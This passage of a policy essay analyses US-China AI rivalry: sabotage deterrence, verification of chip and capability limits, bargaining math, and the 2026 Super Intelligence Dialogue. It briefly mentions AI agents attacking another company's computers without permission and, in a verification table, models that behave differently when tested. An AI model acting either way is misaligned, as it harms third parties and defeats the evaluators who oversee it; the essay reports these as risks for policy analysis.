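The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing. China has to notice an American bid for dominance in time, and the United States has to believe China will leave it alone if it makes no such bid. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend letting rivals see into data centers. They also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

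Sabotage could come too late. If an American company needed six months to get from an AI that can do its own research to one that could disarm China, and Beijing needed three months to notice and four to prepare, the sabotage would come a month late. Any false alarm could also lead to an unprovoked attack on American soil. Suppose the United States makes a real bid in one year out of twenty. If Chinese intelligence detects 80 percent of real bids but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years, about 70 percent of its alarms will be false.

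This openness could help even though Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes races more dangerous. Teams in their model can respond to bad news only by taking less care. Governments that can also threaten or bargain might use the same knowledge to avoid a race.

Sabotage may not achieve much, either. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and cite a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". A company can repair a damaged data center or move the work elsewhere, and it may keep backup copies of its models. A bid for dominance is also hard to define. It has no unmistakable sign like a nuclear explosion, because each better model takes a company a little closer to superintelligence, and no particular step clearly justifies an attack.

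China also has less compute, so equal losses would hurt it more. If the United States has 70 units and China has 10, and each destroys five of the other's, the American advantage grows from sevenfold to thirteenfold. The threat of sabotage might still deter Washington if it feared a wider war, but China would do badly in a long exchange. MAIM therefore looks more useful to China as a threat that could bring Washington to negotiate than as a plan to carry out.

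### What a bargain could contain

An agreement to escape the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe would have to keep both countries below some level of AI capability and let each confirm that the other was complying.

Even if the United States got to superintelligence first, it would have reasons to want this. A Chinese AI that came second could still threaten American nuclear command systems, even if its attacks rarely succeeded. China might also lose control of its AI while rushing to catch up. So getting there first would not end the competition unless Washington could also be sure that China had stopped.

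Some of the things that each side would want to know are much easier to check than others:

| What a government would want to know | How it could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips the other country has | Sales records, satellite photographs, inspections | Smuggled chips and small, scattered sites |
| Whether a data center is training new models or only running finished ones | Inspectors and records of how the chips are used | False records, or training that looks like ordinary use |
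| How good the best unreleased model is | Tests by outside experts | A better model that the company hides, or a model that behaves differently when tested |
| Whether researchers have found a much better method | Spying and people who talk | Almost anything, since a method leaves no physical trace |

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspections. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, and that arms inspections have worked best under those conditions. Those conditions might hold for a secret government project, but they fit today's companies less well, because these companies train their most advanced models to sell them and use the same kinds of chips for research and for customers. Inspectors might also learn trade secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report their own location,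 which would help a government find chips without showing what they were being used for.

A limit on chips also weakens over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 3,700 in three years, few enough to hide. A lasting agreement would also have to limit research into new methods, which is the hardest thing to inspect. But even a delay of a few years could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

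How far China would need to trust the United States depends on what happens if the deal fails. A deal that keeps the two countries level and raises the chance of a safe outcome to 90 percent would be worth 0.54 to the government with an e of 0.8. If the Americans cheat without China noticing, China ends up far behind, which is worth 0.16. Following closely is worth 0.35, so the deal is better only if it has at least an even chance of holding. But if inspectors catch cheating early enough for China to go back to following closely, China loses little by trying, so even inspections that are far from perfect can make a deal worthwhile.

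Spying could help too, because if each country already knows much of what happens in the other's laboratories, inspectors would reveal fewer new secrets and cheating would be harder to hide. Joint safety research would need even less trust, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. If the research succeeded, whoever built superintelligence first would have a better chance of keeping control of it.

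### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk, but not yet about limits of this kind. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Trump and Xi agreed, during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, to set up official talks on AI. The previous round was in May 2024. Later that year, President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

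After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, alongside the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be for the channel to be used, or what each government would have to tell the other.

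The White House also set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An agreement with inspectors and binding limits could easily look like the global governance he rejects.

By November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But six days later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

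Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This covers much more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or had only approved a machine's recommendation.

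The pledge does not limit who builds superintelligence, or how fast. Bessent said competition would not affect the pledge, and in the same interview he also said American companies needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide the future of their tariff truce.

The incident channel may be more useful than the pledge. If American AI agents attacked Chinese computers without anyone's permission, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's, a quick call could help persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason the two governments need to keep talking. It also criticises China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which lets the United States decide much of what the talks are about. It warns that rivalry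 could overshadow the talks.

### Would a larger American lead help the talks?

Some American writers want Washington to get further ahead before it makes a deal. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the lead over China to gain leverage and more time to manage risks, while speeding up work on ways to verify agreements. A country that is far ahead can offer more, because it can slow down without losing first place, and it can walk away from a bad deal more easily.

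There is some precedent for a weaker country agreeing to limit an arms race. In 1922 Japan signed a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States. It accepted this partly because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans. The treaty limited the race for more than a decade, until Japan withdrew. But compliance was easy to check because anyone could count battleships. A navy with three-fifths of its rival's strength could also still defend its own waters, while a country without superintelligence might not be able to defend itself at all.

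Other writers think trying to get further ahead makes a deal less likely. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that racing would be against both countries' interests even if they were level. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that America's aggressive approach could start a conflict and ruin progress toward a global safety framework. The nuclear arms race also gives this view some support. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had atomic bombs, and the two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

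A large lead could also make the United States less interested in a deal. China's promise to slow down is worth much less to the United States if China is two years behind than if it is two months behind. A moderate lead therefore seems better for talks than a very large one, since each country could still gain from the other's restraint.

Beijing should want an early agreement if it expects to fall further behind, and a later one if it expects its new chip factories to close the gap. The opposite is true for Washington. If American officials expect export controls to widen their lead while Chinese officials expect their factories to shrink it, both will think they can get better terms by waiting.
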